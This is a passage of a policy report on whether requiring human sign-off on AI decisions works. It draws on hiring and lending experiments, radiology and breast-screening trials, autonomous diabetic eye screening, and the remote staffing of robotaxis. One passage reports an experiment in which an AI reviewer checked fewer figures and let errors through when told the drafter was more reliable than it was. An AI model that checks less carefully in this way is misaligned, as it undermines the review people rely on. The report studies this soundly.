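The professionals who decided alone did no better than chance, and access to an AI didn't help. The last column probably overstates how well the AI performs, because Gaudeul and colleagues trained the models on the same 528 people whom the professionals later judged and did not keep a separate group for testing.

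Participants who ignored most of the advice still absorbed some of its bias. Those without an AI tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared among participants with the fair AI and became a preference for men among those with the discriminatory AI, where Italian applicants also did worse. In the full report's breakdown, the reversal on gender appears mainly among male participants. A weak influence can have this effect if it always pushes in the same direction, since the participants with the discriminatory AI made more than 5,700 choices in total.

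The fair AI didn't stop people from acting on their own preferences either. Participants who had said beforehand that they preferred Germans or men chose them more often, with or without an AI.

The evidence on differences between the two countries is inconsistent. Without an AI, German participants favoured German applicants and Italian participants showed no preference by nationality. The discriminatory AI shifted choices away from Italian applicants in both countries. According to one passage of the full report, the shift was larger among Italian participants, but according to a later one, the AI influenced Germans more. The GDPR applied in both countries, so a difference between them would not show the effect of different data protection laws.

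Among the bankers, 32% of Germans had never used a decision support system at work, compared with 7% of Italians. Yet participants in the two countries reported relying on the AI to about the same degree, and these reports didn't predict who followed its advice. Auditors may therefore learn very little by asking reviewers how much they rely on a system.

The task also differed from ordinary oversight because participants used AI advice to make a choice, rather than reviewing a decision the AI had already made. Guessing how well a stranger does arithmetic from their age and income gives a loan officer little chance to use professional knowledge. The experiment shows that having a professional make the final choice doesn't by itself cancel out an AI's bias, but not how many errors a loan officer would catch with a real file.

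### People and AI compared with either alone

Many other experiments have found that people with an AI do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations:

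| People and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that involve a decision | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that create content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better | −0.54 |
| People alone, where people were better | +0.46 |

The first row is relevant to a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI for its doctors. A legislator considering a sign-off rule for a system that could run by itself needs a comparison of the human-AI combination with the AI alone. Where the AI was better than the person, adding the person lowered performance. People had the final say in more than 95% of the combinations.

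Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. As an example, they cite a team of researchers that used the same set-up for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

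If this pattern still holds, human sign-off will reduce accuracy in more and more tasks as AI improves. But the experiments all predate current models, and their results varied enormously. The averages also count all errors of a given kind equally, so they can understate the value of a reviewer who makes many small mistakes but prevents a disaster.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that most of the experiments also left out features that help participants learn, such as telling them whether their decisions were right. Humans and AI together did somewhat better in studies that gave this feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when participants also got feedback and with losses when they did not. These comparisons are only suggestive because the studies differed in other ways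 too. The lack of feedback may be realistic for some jobs, such as deciding on loans.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at why experts fail to benefit from AI. In its experiment, 227 paid professional radiologists read chest X-rays using the image alone, the image with an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, the image with the patient's clinical history, or all three. Accuracy meant agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists.

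The AI, which dates from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI's predictions were confident and fell when they were uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated the AI as an independent second opinion although both judgments were based on the same image. Suppose the odds of pneumonia are even until a radiologist sees a shadow that raises them to 4 to 1. The AI then reports the same odds because of the same shadow. The odds are still 4 to 1 (80%), but a radiologist who counts the shadow twice puts them at 16 to 1 (94%).

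The researchers also weighed accuracy against the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, it was best for either a radiologist or the AI to decide alone, and only rarely for a radiologist to decide with the AI's help. A rule that requires a person to confirm every output forbids letting the AI decide alone. Radiologists also read faster as they got used to the software, so a hospital that timed its staff before and after installing an AI could mistake the effect of practice for a benefit of the AI.

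A newer AI produced a similar ranking in *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), a study with 11 radiologists. It measured balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative cases equal weight. The radiologists scored 69.8% alone and 74.3% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 82.4%. The highest score, 84.1%, came when the AI received the radiologists' assessments and made the final decision. This was only a small improvement over the AI alone, but it suggests that people can contribute without making the final decision themselves.

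Pooling independent opinions from people and AI may work better than having one review the other's work. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses based on written case descriptions. Groups that combined several people and several AI systems were the most accurate, because people and AI made different mistakes. But collecting several doctors' opinions on each patient would cost much more than having one doctor sign off.

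### Time and accuracy with language models

Few of the experiments above provide much information about speed, but Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, measured both time and accuracy. When a company sues someone over a debt and that person never responds, a court can grant a default judgment without a hearing. The main court in Los Angeles sends up to 30,000 such cases a year to its staff, who spend about four minutes on each. The researchers audited 188 judgments that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have kept the court from granting them at all.

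The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and asked each to review 12 cases, with a limit of ten minutes per case. The students checked seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued in time. A randomly selected group also saw recommendations from an assistant that used GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and linked every recommendation to passages in the case file.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. A court that already pays people to check these cases would improve accuracy and save time.

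The students added little to the assistant's accuracy. Averaged over the seven requirements, they were right about 88% of the time alone and 94% with the assistant, while the assistant alone was right about 93% of the time. The gain of about one point over the assistant alone was not statistically significant. Checking all seven requirements with the assistant took a little over four minutes, so each additional correct finding took about an hour of review. That time may be well spent if the finding stops a court from taking someone's wages over an invalid debt, but may not be if it corrects an address.

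Most of the improvement from the assistant came from students rejecting fewer valid claims. Each group had only 11 reviews of cases with the most serious defects. Unaided students rejected the claim in 8 of these reviews, and students with the assistant did so in 9. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

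The links to the case file probably helped, because checking a quoted passage is quicker than searching 55 pages for it. A long record of an AI's steps is less useful. In the first of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people who used a detailed list of an AI agent's steps to check its work missed small errors with large consequences. A later design that focused on the steps gave users useful context, but could also give them a reason to trust the agent too much.

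Reviewers probably also check more carefully when they expect more errors. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked short briefs containing nine figures each. When Lijo told it the drafter's true error rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that the rate was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let an error through in 22.5% of briefs. People may behave differently, but a bank that promotes its software's accuracy to its own reviewers should consider that they may check less as a result.

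### Whether oversight rules give false assurance

Green's main objection to human oversight policies is that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies then make faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt. An agency can answer critics of a biased system by pointing to the employee who signs off on its decisions. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that employee.

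Green would instead make the agency justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

The results for the Italian and German professionals support Green's view of what people can do. The law students are a partial counterexample, since they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. None of these experiments tests the more important claim, that oversight rules lead agencies to adopt worse algorithms. Even a weak check may prevent some harm if the agency would have used a biased algorithm anyway, but it does harm overall if the agency adopts the algorithm only because a sign-off makes it politically acceptable. Robodebt fits Green's description, but one scandal can't show how common the problem is.

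Supporters of oversight reply that it fails when organisations set it up badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses four conditions from earlier research: the overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise an error, control over their actions (which exhaustion can remove), and the motivation to do the job properly. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), summarising guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor, lists the freedom to act without fear of repercussions. The advisers in Polish job centres whose managers discouraged overrides had the formal power to override the system but lacked this freedom.

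Faas and colleagues also asked people with expertise in computer science or psychology to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline grades.

The right amount of selective review depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. A law that set one review rate for all systems would require too much review of some or too little of others.

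Choosing the right cases for review is not enough if reviewers miss the errors in them. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, but its experiment did not test the reviewers. The case for better interfaces is also incomplete, because Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. The reply to Green is plausible, but an organisation that relies on it should have to show that its own reviewers catch errors.

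### Tests of oversight

While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, a policy brief from the German economic research institute ZEW (2023) recommended testing human oversight and not relying on it where it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* similarly argues for continuous assessment of how well human control works.

Such tests are hard to make affordable. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests starting with a checklist and running an experiment only if the checklist leaves doubt. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could argue afterwards that its version was the best possible. It is also unclear how often a company should repeat the tests, and whether it should do so after a software update or a change of staff.

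*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI that writes and tests software, proposes measures that an organisation could collect during normal work:

- the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, tracked over time
- how often reviewers override the AI, compared with how often it is wrong
- how long reviews take, compared with the time available
- how well reviewers do the task without the AI
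- how quickly staff can stop the system in a drill

An override rate means little unless the experimenters have planted errors and so know which of the AI's decisions are wrong. A reviewer who never overrides an AI with a known error rate clearly isn't reviewing, but one whose override rate matches the AI's error rate may still be overriding correct decisions. If an AI gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong and a clerk overrides 500 at random, the clerk will catch only about 25 of the errors.

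An organisation also needs evidence from many audits to show that a system can go without human review. Lijo uses a standard statistical rule to estimate how many. An organisation needs about 300 error-free audits in a row to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 for 0.1%.

### What a laboratory leaves out

Experiments can isolate the effect of a type of review better than office records can. However, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that much of the research uses artificial checking tasks and describes a disconnect between research and practice.

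Measuring how often reviewers catch rare errors takes many hours of review. To estimate a catch rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points, a researcher needs about 96 errors. At an error rate of 1%, that means 9,600 files, or 960 hours of work at six minutes per file. Researchers can save time by using cases with many more errors, but reviewers who keep finding errors have a reason to stay alert. The resulting catch rates may therefore be higher than those in an office where a clerk comes across one mistake a week.

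Experiments are also short. The law students worked for four hours, including their training, and the hiring and banking professionals made 12 choices each. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists for longer, using a hospital system's records of more than 100,000 scans. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the lung blood clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%, a change that a one-day experiment would have missed. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as carefully.

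Participants also have much less at stake than they would at work. In the Commission's experiment, a banker who always followed the discriminatory AI would have earned about 43 cents more on average. A real loan officer who wrongly overrides the software may have to explain the mistake to a manager, while one who follows it has an excuse. In interviews after the experiment, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

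Legal liability could lead reviewers to catch more of an AI's errors or fewer. A radiologist who fears a lawsuit might examine the image more carefully, or might accept every warning from the AI because ignoring one would look bad in court. To find out which, researchers would have to vary both the reviewers' liability and the AI's advice, and none of the experiments here did.

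## Clinical trials of AI with fewer human readers

Clinical trials test AI on real patients, with doctors who are accountable for their decisions. The largest are in breast screening, where radiologists check X-ray images called mammograms for cancer. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, which is called double reading. American screening relies on a single reader, according to *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography*, a page by ScreenPoint Medical, which sells AI for breast screening.

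The second radiologist finds cancers that the first one misses. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* analysed 257,671 Danish mammograms and found that the first reader alone detected 63.7% of cancers, compared with 73.9% for the two readers combined. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people screened. At 50 mammograms an hour, a second radiologist would spend about 45 hours reading for each additional cancer.

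In Sweden, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, so AI that replaces the second can save almost half of the reading. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, and federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every one. The same software can help an American radiologist find more cancers or read faster, but it can't halve the number of readings.

### The MASAI trial in Sweden

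MASAI is a randomised trial of AI in the Swedish national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to display only after looking at the image without them.

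A radiologist still read every mammogram, and radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for further tests. MASAI therefore kept prior approval and reduced the number of people who had to give it. The table combines results from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, and Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*:

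| Result | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The number of readings fell by 44.2%. An American clinic that copied the procedure would do more reading than before, because it would have to add a second reader for the riskiest 7% of mammograms.

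The researchers counted readings but didn't time them. At 50 readings an hour, the AI group would have needed about 970 fewer hours of radiologists' time. That saving would disappear only if each reading took 79% longer with AI, which seems unlikely.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between two screenings or within two years of the last one. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. It narrowly ruled out an increase of more than 20%, as it was designed to do.

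The share of cancers detected at screening rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI. This increase is statistically significant but hard to interpret, because doctors diagnosed more cancers in the AI group, although random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same number. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which bring the totals to 420 and 355 when added to the cancers found at screening. Some of the 65 extra cancers are probably ones that will turn up later in the other group, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm. If the AI group had also had 355 cancers, with 82 of them missed at screening, its detection rate would have been about 77%.

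The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Screening with AI also found 21 more cases of non-invasive cancer of the milk ducts, but none of the increase was in the lowest grade, which is the least likely to become dangerous.

#### What the radiologists added

In an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues reported that the AI marked 490 mammograms, about 1% of those it read, as extra high risk. The researchers had told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 women automatically would have sent another 301 for further tests and probably found few additional cancers.

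Radiologists contributed much less by reading mammograms with low scores. In the same analysis, they read 30,464 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, recalled 259 of the women and found six cancers. They needed about 5,000 readings, or 100 hours of work, to find each cancer, compared with 212 readings, or about four hours, for scores of 8 and 9. If nobody had read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, the AI group's remaining workload would have fallen by another two-thirds, but six of the 244 cancers found would have been missed.

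MASAI did not test that trade, and whether to accept it is partly a question of values. Lång and colleagues left the final decision to radiologists partly because this met established medical and legal requirements, whereas the legal position of AI that reads alone was uncertain. They warn that radiologists could come to rely too much on the AI if studies keep showing that it is safe.

### Germany's PRAIM study and other programmes

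*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a larger but non-randomised study of about 460,000 women at 12 German sites. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each could choose to use a viewer with AI. The viewer tagged clearly unsuspicious images as normal. If a radiologist cleared an image that the AI had rated highly suspicious, the viewer displayed a warning and prompted them to look again.

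This warning uses AI to check the radiologist's decision, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings, changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, and found 204 cancers as a result, or about one for every 11 warnings.

After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was about the same. The adjustment was important because the AI group received more of the easy cases. Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they opened an image, and some read the tagged images in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four of a patient's images at once.

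Without adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a gap of about 8%, and recalls were more common with AI. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to correct for this. Several other methods gave similar results, so the correction may well be right, but MASAI didn't need one. Some of the PRAIM researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI.

PRAIM also provides little evidence about labour. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on images tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others, but normal images are easier to read anyway, and the researchers couldn't measure reading times in the group without AI. They calculated that if nobody had read the images tagged as normal, the workload would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Radiologists using AI would have missed 20 cancers, about one in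 every 7,700 tagged images. The calculation uses cases that radiologists did read, so it can't show how they would perform if they saw only the difficult ones.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that screening with AI in Denmark cut reading work by 33.5%, while cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. A programme would get a similar cut by dropping the second reader for two-thirds of its mammograms.

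*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two other prospective studies. In ScreenTrustCAD, also Swedish, one radiologist plus AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists (a ratio of 1.04), and AI as the only reader found about as many (0.98). Even when AI was the only reader, radiologists discussed the suspicious cases before recalling anyone. In AI-STREAM, a South Korean study, radiologists who read alone found 13.8% more cancers with AI than without it. Mammograms in South Korea already had only one reader, so the benefit was additional cancers found rather than fewer readings. The review calculates an average across the three studies but advises against using it, because the studies were designed to answer different questions.

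### Eye screening for people with diabetes

AI is closer to acting alone in screening for diabetic eye disease than in breast screening. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so patients need regular eye examinations. A technician can photograph the retina, and a specialist, a trained grader or AI can then decide whether the patient needs treatment.

#### The trial in Bangladesh

Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, tested such a system at an eye hospital in Rangpur, Bangladesh. They randomly assigned 105 clinic days to two procedures, both of which included an AI examination for eligible patients. On 51 days, patients whom the AI cleared went home without seeing a specialist. On the other 54 days, everyone saw a specialist.

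On days when the AI could clear patients, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by diabetic patients per specialist hour, about 40% more than the 1.14 on other days. Specialists saw 1.12 diabetic patients an hour on both kinds of day, so the whole gain came from 331 patients who saw only the AI. Across all patients, including those without diabetes, the increase was about 21%.

The AI detected 93.9% of the patients whom human graders judged to need a specialist and correctly cleared 84.0% of the rest. If those rates held on the days when the AI could send patients home, about five of the 331 patients it cleared should have seen a specialist, and about 60 others saw one unnecessarily. As a precaution, the researchers advised the cleared patients to have another eye examination after three months instead of the usual 12.

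The result depends on the clinic being overcrowded. Patients arrived without appointments, and far more came than the specialists could see, so other patients immediately filled the places the AI freed. In a clinic with fixed appointments, specialists might have had quieter days until managers changed the schedule. The trial also involved only three specialists, and some of the researchers work for the AI's maker, Digital Diagnostics.

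In the trial, no one checked the AI's output. The 40% gain therefore came from replacing a specialist's examination, and a clinic might have kept much of it even if a cheaper grader had confirmed each result.

#### The cost model from Singapore

Xie, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) compared AI alone with AI plus a human check, though only in a model, in *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme*. Using records of 39,006 patients in Singapore, they estimated annual costs per patient of $77 for human graders, $66 for full automation and $62 for AI with a person checking its positive results.

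Full automation cost more because its false alarms led to unnecessary specialist appointments, which cost more than the few minutes a grader needs to check a result. In their model in *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues (2025) assumed that AI alone correctly cleared 81.8% of patients without serious disease, compared with 99.6% when a person checked its positive results. For every 1,000 such patients, AI alone would send 182 to a specialist, compared with four when a person checked.

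In this model, people review only the patients whom the AI refers, so they can't catch disease that the AI misses, and the detection rate is 89.9% under both arrangements. The result supports human review of referrals, but not a rule that a person must confirm every scan. It also depends on the software, because an AI that correctly cleared 91% of healthy patients would produce half as many false alarms, which might make full automation the cheapest option.

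Human graders can also be fast. *Two Singapore public healthcare AI applications for national screening programs* reports that patients used to wait two to three weeks for results. Before adding AI, Singapore began sending the photographs to central graders, and most reports were then ready within a day, often within an hour.

#### What later studies found

Leigh and colleagues reviewed 18 economic studies of AI eye screening from several countries. Thirteen favoured AI, three were neutral and two were negative. The price of the human alternative varied enormously:

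| Place | Cost of AI screening | Cost of human screening | Study's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo, Norway | $33 | $164 | AI saves money |
| Rural China | $1.45 | $3.21 | AI is cost-effective |
| Thailand | $1.00 | $1.70 | AI is cost-effective |
| Shanghai, China | $9.60 | $10.10 | AI is not cost-effective |

In Oslo, AI replaced an expensive ophthalmologist and saved $131 per examination. In Shanghai, it replaced an expert who graded photographs remotely and saved 50 cents. The Shanghai study assumed that the AI found 80.5% of cases and the expert found all of them, so the small saving could not make up for the missed disease. The two studies used different methods, and the Oslo study assumed that both AI and doctors were always right.

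AI was also more cost-effective in larger health systems, according to a 2025 American study in the same review. In that study, the software cost about $23,000 per site to acquire, connect and support, while an eye specialist's examination cost $172. A site would need to replace about 134 examinations to recover the cost of the software, not counting pay for the staff who take the photographs.

Newer research also suggests that fast results make patients more likely to attend referral appointments, an important benefit that the Bangladesh trial and the Singapore model left out. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a trial in Rwanda that randomised 275 patients whom AI had flagged for referral. Some learned the result immediately and others only after a person had graded their images. In the first group 51.5% attended, compared with 39.6% in the second.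 At those rates, an AI that gives immediate results could miss almost a quarter of the cases that a human grader finds and still get as many patients to a specialist.

The Rwandan result is barely statistically significant. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, a meta-analysis of six studies, found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral appointment after AI-assisted screening, though results varied widely between studies. Most of the six studies also used the immediate result to encourage patients to attend, for instance through counselling, so the increase isn't due to the AI alone. Leigh and colleagues note that most economic studies didn't account for better attendance and so may have undervalued AI.

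Later reviews still tend to favour some human checking. *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* finds that AI screening can reduce costs, particularly when people still do part of the work, as in the Singapore model. It adds that AI mainly relieves staff shortages in rich countries, while in poorer ones it may provide screening where there would otherwise be none. A human check is a small burden in rich countries, but poorer ones may have nobody to do it.

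### Medical AI that acts without a clinician

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the eye-screening system that the clinic in Bangladesh later used under a newer name. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, it was the first diagnostic AI in any medical specialty that could act without a clinician. In a trial of 900 patients, it detected 87.2% of those with disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without. Unusually, the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which removes one reason for a clinic to have a doctor check each result.

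The United States is therefore permissive about eye photographs and strict about mammograms. Human oversight also varies in Europe. Swedish radiologists kept the final say on every mammogram in MASAI, but in 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European approval for ChestLink, which issues reports on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist.

In Britain, hospitals can use an AI called DERM to assess close-up photographs of skin lesions and discharge patients whose lesions look harmless. In 2025, NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service on treatments, recommended using it for three years while hospitals collect more evidence. NICE estimated that DERM could roughly halve the number of urgent referrals that dermatologists have to see. DERM also has European approval for use without human review.

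Practice differs even within Britain. Scotland's eye-screening programme has long used software to separate patients with no sign of disease from those whose images need a human grader (Fleming, Mellor and colleagues, 2024, *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*). England relied on people for the first grading when Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues tested several automated systems as possible replacements (*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*).

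All of these systems act alone mainly when they find nothing wrong, and they pass suspicious cases to a person. Utah went further in January 2026, when it began a trial in which software from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The trial excludes controlled drugs such as strong painkillers. Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the AI can renew prescriptions in that class by itself.

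Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a prescription, and agreement with a doctor doesn't prove that either was right. The 250 reviews are more relevant but still few. By the statistical rule that Lijo applied to audits, even if there were no errors in 250 reviews, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, or 120 wrong renewals in 10,000.

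An AI that can act alone does not necessarily save more labour than one that works with a radiologist. Danish researchers tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four hospitals. It flagged 445 of the 446 X-rays with critical findings and could have reported 7.8% of all the X-rays by itself, which would have removed 78 readings per 1,000 patients. In the MASAI trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, but using AI removed about 920 readings per 1,000 women because standard screening used two readers and only a few mammograms in the AI group needed a second.

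### What the trials can say about differences between countries

MASAI is good evidence about the effects of a law requiring two radiologists to read every mammogram, regardless of what AI could do. In this part of Sweden, such a law would have added about 970 hours of work and probably delayed the detection of some cancers. The trial doesn't show whether Sweden could do without the remaining radiologist, or how well one radiologist would have done without AI, because it tested neither arrangement.

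The trial's results may not apply in other countries. All 16 radiologists worked at one centre, most had years of experience, and they used one brand of AI and one brand of mammography machine. They recalled about 2% of women, whereas German radiologists in PRAIM recalled about 4%. The same AI could therefore prevent more false alarms in Germany, or it could lead radiologists who already recall many women to recall even more.

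In the MASAI trial, AI saved about 18 hours of reading per 1,000 women. If a radiologist costs €100 an hour, a hospital saves money on reading only if the AI costs less than €1.84 per woman. At €25 an hour, the limit is 46 cents. Earlier treatment could justify a higher price, but Hernström and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the trial's economic analysis was still under way.

None of these trials randomly assigned legal requirements. The GDPR applied to both MASAI in Sweden and PRAIM in Germany, but MASAI cut the number of readings by 44% and PRAIM did not cut it, because the researchers chose different procedures. Someone comparing the two countries' screening costs could easily mistake that choice for an effect of regulation. Running the MASAI procedure in several countries at once would show how much the benefit depends on local staffing and habits.

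Trial results also lag behind the technology. Women in MASAI had their mammograms in 2021 and 2022, but the results on interval cancers appeared only in January 2026, because the researchers had to wait two years to see which cancers screening had missed. By then the software in the trial was almost five years old. Regulators who wait for such evidence will usually be deciding about newer AI than the trial tested. MASAI's researchers stored the mammograms so that they can run updated software on the same images and compare its scores with the women's outcomes.

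## Robotaxi fleets and the remote staff each country requires

Robotaxis are driverless taxis that passengers order through an app. Companies employ remote staff to help when a vehicle gets stuck. A law that limits how many vehicles each employee may cover could add to the cost of every ride. Companies in the United States and China have published some of their staffing figures, so we can compare how much oversight they pay for.

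### What remote workers do

Companies usually start testing robotaxis with a safety driver in each vehicle, who sits behind the wheel, watches the road and can take over at any moment. In remote driving, someone in an office steers and brakes over a wireless link. This also takes one worker per vehicle, and it becomes dangerous if the link is slow. In remote assistance, the employee only gives the driving software information or advice, and the software decides what to do with it.

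Most American companies rely on remote assistance. Seven of them described their arrangements in letters to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in February and March 2026. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that staff cannot steer or brake Aurora's driverless trucks, and that a truck that gets no answer to a request should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

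Waymo's letter gives the most detail. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, handles a typical request like this:

1. The vehicle's software comes across something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request. It stays in control of the vehicle in the meantime.
2. Waymo assigns the request to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of task.
3. The agent looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path.
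4. The software compares the advice with its current surroundings and follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent becomes available to other vehicles.

The process takes seconds, and the software resolves the vast majority of problems before the agent answers. A separate team in the United States handles collisions, police and towing.

Waymo's agents don't watch vehicles between requests. They review only the cases the software selects, so they can't correct a mistake the software doesn't detect. Waymo also says remote assistance isn't meant to help vehicles avoid collisions. Hiring more agents would therefore probably do little to prevent crashes, although it could free stuck vehicles sooner.

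Companies give their remote workers different powers. May Mobility's staff can approve manoeuvres the vehicle may not make by itself, which amounts to prior approval in rare cases. Tesla's staff can drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training.

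### National rules

China's transport ministry is the only authority compared here that has set a ratio of remote staff to vehicles. Its *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) call for at least one remote safety officer for every three vehicles (a ratio of "no less than 1:3").

The limit applies only to fully autonomous taxis in designated areas, and only if the city government has approved remote staffing. Buses must carry a driver or safety officer, and trucks should in principle. Safety officers must be able to take control of a vehicle in an emergency. Their job is therefore closer to supervision than the work of Waymo's agents, so the limit of three vehicles per safety officer isn't directly comparable to the figure of 40 for Waymo's agents.

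Read literally, the guidelines even require a safety officer on board any taxi that is only "highly automated", the Chinese term for a vehicle that drives itself under set conditions. Today's robotaxis fit that description, yet many carry no employee.

Chinese companies also report far more than three vehicles per remote worker. One possible reason is that the guidelines cover vehicles the industry ministry has approved as products, whereas many robotaxis run under city permits for "demonstration operations". The guidelines are also only a trial version, and CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated them, had found no final version by October 2025. Shenzhen, Wuhan and Beijing have passed their own regulations on driverless vehicles. The guidelines allow local authorities to set stricter rules but don't mention looser ones, so it is unclear how much legal force the limit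 has.

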